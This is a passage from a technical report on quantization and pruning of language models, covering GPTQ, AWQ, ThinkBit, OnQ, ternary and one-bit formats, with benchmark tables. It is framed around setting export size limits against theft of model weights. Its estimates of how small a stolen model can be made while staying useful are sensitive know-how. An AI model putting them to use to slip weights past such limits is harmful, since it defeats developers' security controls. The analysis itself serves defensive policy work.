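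Much of this research is about rounding a layer's inputs as well as its weights, because chips calculate faster when both use fewer bits. Inputs tend to have worse outliers than weights. But they are not stored in the file, so someone who cares only about file size can leave them at 16 bits and avoid the error from rounding them.

### GPTQ and activation-aware scaling

Rounding every weight to its nearest value keeps the errors in the weights small, but it can leave a larger error in the layer's output, which is the error that matters. Suppose two inputs to a layer almost always have the same value, so that the output depends only on the sum of their two weights, 0.34 and 0.33. With a step of 0.1, both weights round to 0.3, and the sum falls from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding the first weight's error of 0.04 to the second weight before rounding makes the second weight 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. The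 sum is then 0.70, so the output is closer to the original even though the second weight is further from its own original value.

GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to whole matrices. The engineer runs a sample of text through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer, one column per token. The goal is a rounded matrix Ŵ that changes the layer's output on these inputs as little as possible:

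$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert (W-\hat W)X \rVert_F^2 \;=\; \min_{\hat W}\ \operatorname{tr}\!\left((W-\hat W)\,H\,(W-\hat W)^\top\right), \qquad H = XX^\top$$

The left side is the sum of squared output errors. The matrix H records how large each input tends to be and which inputs rise and fall together. Checking every combination of rounded values is impossible, so GPTQ rounds one column at a time. After it rounds column l, it adjusts each column j that it has not yet rounded:

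$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - (w_l - \hat w_l)\,\frac{U_{lj}}{U_{ll}}$$

U is an upper triangular matrix with UᵀU = H⁻¹. If two inputs always move together, the fraction is close to −1 and the whole error passes to the other column, as in the example. If the inputs are unrelated, the fraction is close to zero and the other column stays as it was. Chen and colleagues rounded a 7-billion-parameter model in 16 minutes on one graphics processor.

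Ji Lin and colleagues developed activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) in 2023. It also uses sample text, but it protects the important weights in advance instead of correcting errors afterwards. Weights that multiply large inputs matter most, so AWQ makes them larger before rounding and makes their inputs smaller by the same factor. If it doubles a weight and halves its input, the product is unchanged, but the rounding error affects the output only half as much, as long as the larger weight does not raise the scale of its group. AWQ tries several factors, keeps those with the smallest output error and merges them into the stored weights.

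Most current methods build on GPTQ and AWQ or are compared with them. Chen and colleagues' BPDQ keeps GPTQ's objective and error correction but lets the spacing of the rounded values differ from group to group. AWQ is also used unmodified. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team publishes an official AWQ version of Qwen3-32B.

### Results at four bits

Large models lose little at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues rounded Qwen2.5-72B with GPTQ at 4.31 bits per weight. Its score fell from 90.8 to 90.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 83.4 to 82.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The smaller Ministral3-8B lost about a point on GSM8K and fell from 54.0 to 51.2 on MATH-500.

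Lian and colleagues compared rounding methods on six reasoning tests and three general ones. The table shows average scores for two of the models they tested.

| Version | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, general | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | Qwen3-30B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bf16 | 72.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| 4 bits, nearest value | 61.2 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 72.3 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6 | 60.7 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
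| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7 | 60.3 | 68.4 | 68.7 |

Each test used at most 100 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little. At 4 bits, the larger model did about as well as the original even when every weight was simply rounded to the nearest available value. The smaller model needed GPTQ or AWQ to stay close to its original reasoning score.

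The results for A.X K2, a large South Korean model, are similar. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that moving the model's experts from an 8-bit format to NVFP4 lowered the average score on eleven tests from 78.95 to 78.19. The losses were largest in mathematics, about 2.5 points each on GSM8K and MATH, while one coding score rose by a point. The minimum memory needed to run the model fell 43 percent, from 646 to 370 GB. These tests may overstate the loss from a smaller file, because the developers also rounded the experts' inputs to 4 bits. They may also understate it, because the comparison starts from 8 bits, not 16, and the tests used the base model, which does not write long chains of reasoning.

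### Results at three bits

At 3 bits, the gap between scores on easy and hard tasks widens. In tests by Lian and colleagues, AWQ reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 94 to 89 on GSM8K and from 76.7 to 20.0 on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The average on general tests dropped by only about three points, so those tests alone would have made this copy look nearly intact.

In *Right on Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. They compared GPTQ with AutoRound, which uses gradient descent to tune how each weight is rounded, and with their own method, OnQ, which trains the rounded model further on text it generates itself. The table gives average scores at 3 bits with groups of 128.

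| Model | Original, 16 bits | GPTQ | AutoRound | OnQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9 | 72.7 | 69.6 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 79.2 |

GPTQ's recovery is 93 percent for the largest model and 24 percent for the smallest. The 1.7-billion-parameter copy scored only 10 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would give about 25 percent, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. Some GPTQ and AutoRound runs had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer instead of 32,768, which may have lowered their scores. But a shorter limit can hardly explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter copy solved only 54 percent of the GSM8K problems, which need little reasoning, when the original solved 91 percent.

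The collapse is a failure of plain GPTQ on a small model, not of 3-bit rounding in general. AutoRound kept an average of 52.0 at 3 bits, and further training raised it to 60.8. On the two larger models, GPTQ did better than AutoRound.

Even the mild average loss of the 8-billion-parameter model hides large differences between tasks.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, 16 bits | Qwen3-8B, 3 bits with GPTQ | Change |
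|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 95.2 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 95.7 | 94.9 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 88.2 | 87.0 | −1.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 84.0 | −3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.9 | 50.3 | −9.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programs) | 73.6 | 63.4 | −10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 71.9 | 57.4 | −14.4 |

Part of this pattern arises because some tests are too easy to separate a good copy from a somewhat weaker one. Competition problems also require much longer reasoning, which gives small errors more chances to add up. The original model's answers are about three times as long on LiveCodeBench as on the two simpler code tests.

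Larger models hold up better at 3 bits as well. In tests by Lian and colleagues, Qwen3-30B kept its reasoning average with GPTQ (74.7 against 74.8). Chen and colleagues found that with AWQ at 3.30 bits per weight, Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.6 on MATH-500, compared with 55.8 at 16 bits, while Ministral3-8B fell from 54.0 to 46.6. However, these MATH-500 runs used ordinary short answers, and Kim found that a 3-bit file of a 27-billion-parameter model can nearly match the original in competition mathematics and still fail at long software tasks. There is much less public evidence on how the largest models do on such tasks at 3 bits.

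No rounding method is best everywhere. At 3 bits, GPTQ scores higher than AWQ on both Qwen3 models in the reasoning tests by Lian and colleagues, but AWQ scores higher on their third model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 (36.5 against 28.3). AWQ also beats GPTQ on MATH-500 for all three models that Chen and colleagues compare in detail. The two studies differ in sample text, group size and style of answer. When setting a size limit, it is safest to assume that an attacker will try several methods and keep the best copy.

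### Models released in four bits

The fourfold saving from 16 bits to 4 applies only if the developer's own file is in bf16, which is no longer the case for many of the leading open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models store their expert weights in MXFP4. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit experts, and according to *GSQ* (2026), its trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 is also natively 4-bit, so the file is far smaller than the 2,000 GB it would fill in bf16. *VR-SparseQuant* (November 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash among the newer models that come with quantized weights.

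Several of these developers also round weights during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek did this for that model family, whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. During the later stages of training, the optimizer kept a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights, but each training step rounded them to MXFP4 and ran the model with the rounded values. The model learned to work with 4-bit experts, and DeepSeek serves it in the same form. Someone who wants to run the model gains nothing by stealing the master copy, because the 4-bit experts are already the full-quality version. NVIDIA has gone further and used NVFP4 during pretraining. Its 12-billion-parameter test model scored 76.6 on a knowledge test, against 77.4 for a model trained in an 8-bit format, according to Jokar.

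Developers usually confine the 4-bit format to the experts, which make up most of a large MoE model and have few outliers. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters and MXFP4 weights, with quantization-aware training from the first fine-tuning stage onward. About 2.72 trillion of the parameters belong to the experts, according to hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a converted version of the model. The full tensor inventory in *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, another conversion, confirms that every routed expert is in 4 bits and that the attention matrices and output head are not.

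At 4.25 bits each, the experts take 1,445 GB. If the other 80 billion parameters are in bf16, they take 160 GB, and the whole file comes to about 1,600 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter, compared with 5,600 GB if everything were in bf16. Rounding the experts further, to 3 bits with groups of 128, would shrink the 1,600 GB file by 24 percent, to about 1,220 GB.

AI companies rarely disclose the format of their closed models, so outsiders often don't know which starting point applies. Someone who divides the size of a 4-bit file by four is assuming a copy with about one bit per parameter, far below what ordinary rounding can deliver. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone assumed that Kimi K3 was stored in bf16 and set the export budget at half the bf16 size, or 2,800 GB, the complete model would fit with 1,200 GB to spare.

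## Rounding weights to two bits or fewer

At two bits per weight, ordinary rounding methods leave a language model almost useless. Newer methods search for better rounded values and then train the rounded model further. Using these methods, a 14-billion-parameter model fits in 3.74 GB, about an eighth of its original size, and still solves 95 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy drops more on harder tasks, and rounding to one bit per weight does much more damage.

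### Why plain rounding fails

Two bits can represent only four values. Ordinary rounding sets the scale from the largest weight in a group, and at two bits the scale equals that weight's magnitude. Every weight then rounds to zero or to plus or minus the scale, which leaves the fourth value unused. In the group of eight weights that illustrated 4-bit rounding, 0.70 stays at 0.70, 0.48 rises to 0.70, and the other six, including −0.33, become zero.

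A better scale reduces the damage but cannot remove it. Sukthanker and Cameron calculated the smallest possible error for weights that follow a bell curve, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights. The table gives the mean squared error as a share of the weights' variance. The one-bit figure, 1 − 2/π, follows from the same bell curve.

| Possible values per weight | Bits per weight, with scale | Error |
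|---|---|---|
| 8 (3-bit) | 3.125 | 3.8% |
| 4 (2-bit) | 2.125 | 14.6% |
| 3 (ternary) | 1.71 | 18.7% |
| 2 (1-bit) | 1.125 | about 36% |

A ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale that it shares with other weights. Storing one of three values takes at least log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per weight, and the shared scale adds 0.125 bits per weight.

Going from three bits to two nearly quadruples the error, and each layer passes its distorted output to the next. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8 on nine benchmarks before quantization, 76.4 when GPTQ reduced it to 3 bits, and 2.9 at 2 bits. The 2-bit GPTQ copy scored 6 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it mostly failed to produce usable answers. A 2-bit copy made with AutoRound averaged 33.9 on the nine benchmarks.

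GPTQ's results at two bits also depend heavily on the settings. Alimaskina and colleagues' 2-bit GPTQ copy of the same model solved 53 percent of GSM8K, while Zheng and colleagues' copy solved 1 percent, so neither would be much use for mathematics.

### ThinkBit's five stages

Sukthanker and Cameron developed ThinkBit on Qwen3-1.7B, then applied it with the same settings to the Qwen3 versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each rounded weight is a small whole number, called its code, multiplied by a scale that it shares with 127 neighboring weights.

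The first stage decides how many bits each layer gets. Rounding does the most harm in layers that have large inputs and whose outputs strongly affect the model's predictions. ThinkBit therefore measures the sensitivity of layer ℓ as

$$S_\ell = \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2$$

where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the layer's output. Each layer can be ternary, 2-bit or 3-bit, and it gets the option b with the lowest value of

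$$S_\ell N_b + \lambda\, n_\ell B_b$$

Here N is the rounding error and B is the number of bits per weight, as in the table above, and n is the number of weights in the layer. The penalty per bit, λ, is the same for all layers. The software raises λ until the whole model fits the size target.

This rule alone never assigns 2 bits to a layer, because a mixture of ternary and 3-bit layers has a slightly lower error than 2-bit layers of the same average size. With a target of 2.0 bits per weight, Qwen3-1.7B ended up 75 percent ternary, 19 percent 3-bit and 6 percent 2-bit. The 2-bit share comes from a separate rule that keeps some attention matrices at 2 bits or more.

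The second stage searches for good codes. It uses a method that *GSQ* introduced, which turns the choice of a code into something gradient descent can adjust. During the search, each weight is a blend of its candidate codes:

$$\tilde c = \sum_k \pi_k v_k, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{\exp\left((\kappa z_k + \varepsilon_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\kappa z_j + \varepsilon_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The v's are the candidate codes, the z's are adjustable preferences for them, and the ε's are random noise that keeps alternatives in play. A weight with candidates 1, 2 and 3 and shares of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 counts as 2.2 for the moment. As the search goes on, the software changes κ and τ so that nearly all of the share goes to one candidate, and at the end it keeps the preferred one. (For 2-bit layers, ThinkBit uses a variant that tries out one code at a time instead of a blend.)

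The search adjusts codes and scales together so that each block of layers produces nearly the same output as the original block. Each block takes its input from the blocks ThinkBit has already rounded, so later blocks can compensate for earlier errors. *GSQ* compared this kind of search with GPTQ on Llama-3.1-70B. Across five multiple-choice tests, the model averaged 57.4 with GPTQ at 2.25 bits per weight and 75.6 with GSQ at 2.13, compared with 79.0 before rounding. GSQ also improved a public 2-bit file of Qwen3-8B, raising its average on three harder benchmarks from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the file format.

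Searching block by block still leaves small errors that add up across the model. After this stage, Qwen3-1.7B scored only 14.8 on MATH-500. The third stage freezes the codes and retrains the scales and a few normalization weights, which together make up less than 1 percent of the model. This training brings the rounded model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's, and it raised the MATH-500 score to 47.5 without increasing the model's size.

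Retuning changed half of the scales by less than about 6 percent. Given the same input, the average relative error between a block's output and the original block's rose from 0.079 to 0.094. But the divergence between the two models' final predictions fell by more than half, so errors in different layers must partly cancel out.

The fourth stage is quantization-aware training, which lets the codes change again. As in DeepSeek's training with 4-bit experts, each weight has a temporary 32-bit master copy. When training pushes that copy past the midpoint between two codes, the weight's code changes. In one long run, 6.4 percent of the codes changed, each by one step.

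The choice of training text affected reasoning more than leaving out any of the stages did. With a general mixture, in which no model-written answer was longer than 4,096 tokens, the MATH-500 score fell from 47.5 to 43.0. Sukthanker and Cameron then trained for longer on a mixture in which complete reasoning traces made up about 60 percent. On a smaller version of the file, this raised the MATH-500 score from 46.7 to 73.0 and the AIME score from 1.0 to 12.3.

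That smaller version also stores its embedding matrix and output head in 2 bits. At 16 bits, the embedding matrix accounted for 64 percent of the file. Rounding it shrank the file from 0.98 to 0.52 GB and lowered the MATH-500 score by less than a point.

In the last stage, ThinkBit chooses between the copy with retuned scales and the copy with further training. Each copy answers 313 mathematics problems four times, and ThinkBit keeps the better one if the difference is statistically significant. On this basis, it rejected the further training on the general mixture and accepted the training on reasoning traces for the two smaller models. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was not significant.

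These steps need far less text than training a model from scratch. The search uses 57 million tokens, training the scales uses 268 million, and the final training uses up to 2.1 billion. But the search and both rounds of training use the original model as a reference, so someone who has only a badly rounded file cannot repeat them.

### A teacher that corrects the rounded model's own text

ThinkBit trains the rounded model on fixed texts. When the model later writes on its own, an early mistake forces it to continue from text unlike its training texts, which makes further mistakes more likely. OnQ, the method of Zheng and colleagues, addresses this by having the original model correct what the rounded model writes.

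1. Round every weight to the nearest value, then tune each block until its output is close to that of the original block.
2. Give the rounded model a question and let it write a response.
3. At every token of the response, compute the original model's probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far, including any mistakes.
4. Adjust the rounded model to bring its probabilities closer to these, then start again with new questions.

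If p is the original model's probability for token v and q is the rounded model's, the training minimizes

$$D = \sum_v \left[\alpha_v\, p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v} + (1-\alpha_v)\, q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}\right], \qquad \alpha_v = \frac{p_v}{p_v+q_v}$$

The first term is better at raising probabilities that are much too low, and the second is better at lowering those that are much too high. For each token, the factor α puts more weight on the term that suits its error.

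At first, the rounded model repeats itself too much for long responses to be worth correcting. For Qwen3-1.7B, repetition made up 7 percent of the first 4,000 tokens of a response and 21 percent of the tokens after the first 8,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore limited responses to 4,096 tokens at the start and later raised the limit to 16,384. After 100 training steps, repetition had fallen to about 1 percent. Training took 300 to 400 steps in total.

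The table shows average scores on the nine benchmarks at 2 bits. ReasoningQAT is a competing method that trains on fixed answers.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 67.6 | 79.9 | 81.8 |
| Nearest value | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| GPTQ | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| OnQ, after tuning the blocks | 23.4 | 43.0 | 50.1 |
| ReasoningQAT | 40.8 | 53.3 | 60.2 |
| OnQ, complete | 45.2 | 65.0 | 70.7 |

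To check that the gain came from the self-written text, Zheng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B from the same starting point, with the same formula and the same number of response tokens. The copy trained on its own answers scored 69.4 on MATH-500, compared with 61.0 for the copy trained on fixed answers. The OnQ model got stuck repeating itself on 2.4 percent of the MATH-500 questions, while models trained with fixed-answer methods did so on 11 to 54 percent.

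ThinkBit and OnQ work quite differently but get similar results. With Qwen3-8B, ThinkBit scores 92.2 on MATH-500 and OnQ scores 90.6, under slightly different test conditions. This agreement makes it less likely that either result is a fluke. Sukthanker and Cameron suggest adding on-policy distillation, the kind of training OnQ uses, to ThinkBit, so higher scores are probably possible at two bits.

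### Nominal and real bit widths

Files with the same label can differ in size by a factor of two. OnQ uses the number format of an earlier method, EfficientQAT. Sukthanker and Cameron's "2-bit" EfficientQAT copy of Qwen3-8B takes 4.35 GB because its embedding matrix and output head are still at 16 bits, while ThinkBit's copy takes 2.08 GB. The table compares labels with what the files store.

| Copy | Label | Stored bits per parameter |
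|---|---|---|
| EfficientQAT, Qwen3-1.7B | 2-bit | 4.65 |
| Unsloth, Qwen3-1.7B | 2-bit | 2.82 to 3.62 |
| Unsloth, Qwen3-14B | 2-bit | 2.42 to 3.12 |
| ThinkBit, Qwen3-1.7B | 2-bit | 2.42 |
| ThinkBit, Qwen3-14B | 2-bit | 2.03 |
| Ternary Bonsai, Qwen3-1.7B | 1.58-bit | 2.15 |

Unsloth's files exceed 2 bits because they keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. ThinkBit's copy of the smallest model exceeds 2 bits because it has more weights than the original. It stores the embedding matrix and output head separately, while the original uses one matrix for both.

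Bonsai is a family of very low-bit models that the company PrismML makes from Alibaba's Qwen models. In the ternary versions, all the large matrices are ternary, including the embedding matrix and the output head. The files take more than the theoretical 1.585 bits per weight because they store each weight in two bits and leave one of the four codes unused. According to PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf*, each group of 128 weights takes 34 bytes, 32 for the weights and two for the scale.

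Ternary weights can be packed into fewer than two bits each. Five of them have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a byte has 256 possible values, so five weights fit in eight bits, or 1.6 bits each. PrismML's first ternary model with 27 billion parameters, released in July 2026, used two bits per weight and took 7.2 GB, although PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* put the ideal size at 5.9 GB. By September, the next version had reached that size at 1.76 bits per weight, according to PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B*.

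Packing doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't reduce the model's quality. Storing each weight in two bits is convenient for the software that runs the model, but someone who only wants to move the file can pack it more tightly and unpack it later. The tightly packed size is therefore the relevant one for an export budget. For the ternary Bonsai 8B, that is about 1.75 GB instead of the published 2.18 GB.

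### Scores by file size

Sukthanker and Cameron ran the same tests on all the copies in the next table. The AIME column is the average over 16 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

| Copy | GB | Bits per parameter | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 29.5 | 16 | 97.5 | 73.6 |
| Unsloth, larger 2-bit file | 5.75 | 3.12 | 95.0 | 63.0 |
| Unsloth, smallest 2-bit file | 4.47 | 2.42 | 85.2 | 26.7 |
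| ThinkBit | 3.74 | 2.03 | 94.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 16.4 | 16 | 96.9 | 71.2 |
| Unsloth, larger 2-bit file | 3.28 | 3.21 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| Unsloth, smallest 2-bit file | 2.61 | 2.54 | 35.2 | 1.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 2.18 | 2.13 | 83.7 | 24.4 |
| ThinkBit | 2.08 | 2.03 | 92.2 | 46.9 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.16 | 1.13 | 71.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 3.44 | 16 | 91.2 | 41.4 |
| ThinkBit | 0.52 | 2.42 | 73.0 | 12.3 |
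| Ternary Bonsai | 0.46 | 2.15 | 46.4 | 1.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 0.25 | 1.15 | 28.7 | 0.7 |

The rounding method matters as much as the file size. Unsloth's smallest file of Qwen3-8B is a quarter larger than ThinkBit's but solves fewer than half as many MATH-500 problems. Someone who tested only Unsloth's file would greatly overestimate the size of the smallest useful copy of this model.

The best method also depends on the capability being tested. On HumanEval, the original Qwen3-8B scores 63.4, ThinkBit's copy 47.0 and the 1-bit Bonsai copy 61.0. The Bonsai copy, a 1.16 GB file, keeps 96 percent of the original's score on HumanEval's short programs but 18 percent of its score on AIME. PrismML has not published its training data, so the reason its copies do so well on code is unclear.

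A large model at two bits usually beats a smaller model at higher precision. ThinkBit's 2.08 GB copy of Qwen3-8B does better on both mathematics tests than the original Qwen3-1.7B, which takes 3.44 GB. This advantage disappears among the smallest copies. Qwen3-0.6B, rounded to eight bits, takes 0.64 GB and scores 76.0 on MATH-500, three points more than ThinkBit's 0.52 GB copy of Qwen3-1.7B.

The two files differ in size, so this comparison is not quite fair. At four bits, Qwen3-0.6B takes 0.40 GB and scores 69.2. A straight line between its 4-bit and 8-bit scores gives 72.6 at 0.52 GB, close to ThinkBit's 73.0. For mathematics, then, heavily rounding a 1.7-billion-parameter model gains almost nothing over starting with a smaller one. The larger model keeps its advantage in other areas, such as general knowledge, where it scores 47.0 on MMLU against 40.1 for the 8-bit copy of the smaller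 model.

### Whether larger models lose less

In the ThinkBit results, rounding lowers AIME scores less in larger models, by 29 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 24 at 8 billion and 16 at 14 billion. Larger models also start closer to a perfect score, which could make their losses look smaller, but the pattern also holds for the number of wrong answers. On MATH-500, rounding triples that number for the smallest model and doubles it for the largest.

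Larger models tend to lose less at two bits even without elaborate repairs. With plain GPTQ, Alimaskina and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost 43 points on GSM8K, while Qwen3-32B lost only 2.5. *GSQ* found that a 2-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 kept most of its reasoning and coding ability.

Some nominally one-bit methods are exceptions. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that reduce most weights to a plus or minus sign after training. The table gives their average accuracy on a set of standard tests, where a completely broken model scores about 25.

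| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5 | 79.1 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| BiLLM | 35.4 | 28.3 | 33.7 | 61.2 |
| STBLLM | 29.4 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.9 |
| ARB-LLM | 46.2 | 60.8 | 49.9 | 69.6 |
| HBLLM | 55.4 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 67.3 |

Every method does much better on the larger Qwen3 model, but three of the four do worse on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model than on the 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models usually, but not always, tolerate rounding better, and a good result on one model family may not carry over to another.

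### Whether hard tasks fail first

OnQ's 2-bit copy of Qwen3-8B keeps 98 percent of the original's score on GSM8K and 95 percent on MATH-500. It keeps only 75 percent on LiveCodeBench's competition programming problems and 61 percent on AIME. Alimaskina and colleagues found an even steeper drop with GPTQ on Qwen3-32B, which lost 2.5 points on GSM8K, 28 on MATH-500 and 53 on AIME.

Further training can change this order. PrismML tested a common 2-bit file of Qwen3.6-27B and its own ternary version against the original:

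| Test | Original, 54 GB | Common 2-bit file, 9.4 GB | Ternary Bonsai, 5.9 GB if tightly packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 93.4 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 93.3 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.8 | 56.4 | 82.8 |

The common file fits the pattern, with a small loss in general knowledge and large losses in competition mathematics and programming. The ternary model loses about five or six points on all three tests. Its largest losses include 11 points on a test of questions about images and 9 on a test of conversations with tools. Rounding seems to damage long reasoning most, and training seems to restore mainly the skills it covers. Sukthanker and Cameron saw a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces. Its AIME score rose from 28.8 to 46.9, but its HumanEval score fell from 53.0 to 47.0.

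Long agent tasks are the most fragile of all. PrismML advertised Bonsai 2 as keeping 98.2 percent of the benchmark average of Qwen3.8-27B. On DeepSWE, it solved nothing. In November 2026 the company released Bonsai 2.5, which has the same base model and size but more training in using tools, recovering from failed steps and keeping to a goal. KIberblick's *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives PrismML's results:

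| Copy | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, 53.8 GB | 30.1 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Bonsai 2, 5.9 GB | 0 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Bonsai 2.5, 5.93 GB | 27.0 | 60.1 | 75.6 |

In about two months, model files of the same size went from solving none of the DeepSWE tasks to reaching 90 percent of the original's score. An export budget based on the September model would have been out of date by the end of November. A budget based on Kim's 2-bit NariQ file of the same base model would also have been too high for this capability. That file takes 6.8 GB and kept 75 percent of the original's DeepSWE score in his tests.

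These are the company's own figures, and results from other users are mixed. KIberblick reports that Bonsai 2 got stuck in loops on long agent runs, and that several people who tried it thought the claim of near-lossless compression was exaggerated. Part of the improvement in Bonsai 2.5 may be skill gained from extra training that the original model did not get, rather than recovery of what compression lost. That difference matters for judging the compression method, but not for judging what someone could do with the file.

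### One bit per weight

Most methods described as quantizing a trained model to one bit use more than one bit per weight, because they keep the most important weights at higher precision and store extra scales and the positions of those weights. When Zhao and colleagues counted all this storage, the four methods in their comparison used between 2.5 and 3.5 bits per weight, more than ThinkBit's mostly ternary models.

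Their own method, AF1, does keep to one bit for the matrices it compresses. It replaces each matrix with the product of two matrices that contain only plus and minus ones, along with a few scaling vectors:

$$W \approx \left(a \odot A \odot m^\top\right)\left(B \odot b^\top\right)$$

A and B hold the signs, a, m and b hold the scales, and ⊙ means that each scale multiplies a whole row or column. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A can have 2,048 columns and B 2,048 rows. The two together then hold 16.8 million signs, exactly one for each original weight. The product can take many different values, whereas a single matrix of signs can only take two per scale. (With fewer columns and rows, the same construction uses less than one bit per weight.)

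AF1 also gives more storage to layers where errors do more harm, and it retrains the scales at the end, much as ThinkBit does. Zhao and colleagues report that it beats the earlier methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with less than half the bits. But they measured perplexity and scores on short standard tests, which are poor evidence of how well a model handles long reasoning.

The one-bit figure also leaves out the parts that AF1 does not compress. Qwen3-8B has about 1.24 billion weights in its embedding matrix and output head. If these stay at 16 bits and the other 6.95 billion weights take one bit each, the file is about 3.4 GB, well above ThinkBit's 2.08 GB.

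PrismML's 1-bit models round the embedding matrix and output head too, so their files are small. The exact size depends on the format. The 1-bit Bonsai 8B takes 1.16 GB in the version Sukthanker and Cameron tested and 1.28 GB in the version described in PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*. The 1-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B takes 3.9 GB and averages 76.1 on PrismML's 15 benchmarks, against 80.5 for the ternary version and 85.1 for the original. The common 2-bit file averages 72.7, though it is more than twice the size of the 1-bit version.

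Going from two bits to one does not yet help in mathematics. The 1-bit Bonsai 8B is more than twice the size of ThinkBit's two-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B, but its MATH-500 and AIME scores are almost the same. Bonsai does score higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (57.8 against 47.0), and is much better at writing short programs. The two models were trained differently, so better training might still make one-bit models competitive in mathematics.

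### Models trained with few bits from the start

A developer can also train a model with ternary or one-bit weights from the start. The BitNet models are the best-known examples. As in quantization-aware training of a finished model, the developer keeps a higher-precision copy of every weight during training and discards it afterwards.

*pQuant* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as promising but limited. It cites earlier work in which a one-bit BitNet model reached 90 percent of the accuracy of a comparable 16-bit model, and a ternary model with 3 billion parameters nearly matched 16-bit accuracy. In the paper's own experiments, however, one-bit models gained much less from extra parameters than 16-bit models did. The opposite usually happens when researchers round a finished model.

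Zhang and colleagues suspect that one-bit training prevents the model from concentrating important information in a few weights. In a 16-bit Llama model, a small share of the weights affected the output much more than the rest did. In a one-bit BitNet model of the same size, all the weights mattered about equally.

Their method, pQuant, therefore gives the model a small 8-bit part next to the one-bit part. In the smallest model, 96 percent of the weights have one bit and 4 percent have eight, for an average of

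$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 8 = 1.28 \text{ bits}$$

With this addition, a model with 700 million parameters matched a BitNet model with 1.3 billion. The largest pQuant model had only 2.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold in models as large as the leading ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several interchangeable 8-bit parts, only one of which acts on each token. They report that this version matches 16-bit models. It runs almost as fast as the basic version, but the file has to hold every part. With eight parts, for example, the smallest model would need 0.96 + 8 × 0.32 = 3.5 bits for each parameter of the basic design, so it would no longer count as a one-bit model under a size limit.

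This kind of training starts from random weights, so a thief can't use it to shrink an existing model. But if a leading developer adopted it, the developer's own full-quality file would be about a ninth of the size of a bf16 file with the same number of parameters, even before any compression.

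## Removing weights and experts

Pruning makes a model smaller by deleting weights instead of storing each one in fewer bits. Deleting scattered weights saves less space than those weights took up, because the file must also record which weights remain. Deleting whole experts from an MoE model avoids this overhead. A trillion-parameter model that lost half its experts kept 98 percent of its score on general tests, but other tests of pruned models show much larger losses.

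### What a deleted weight saves

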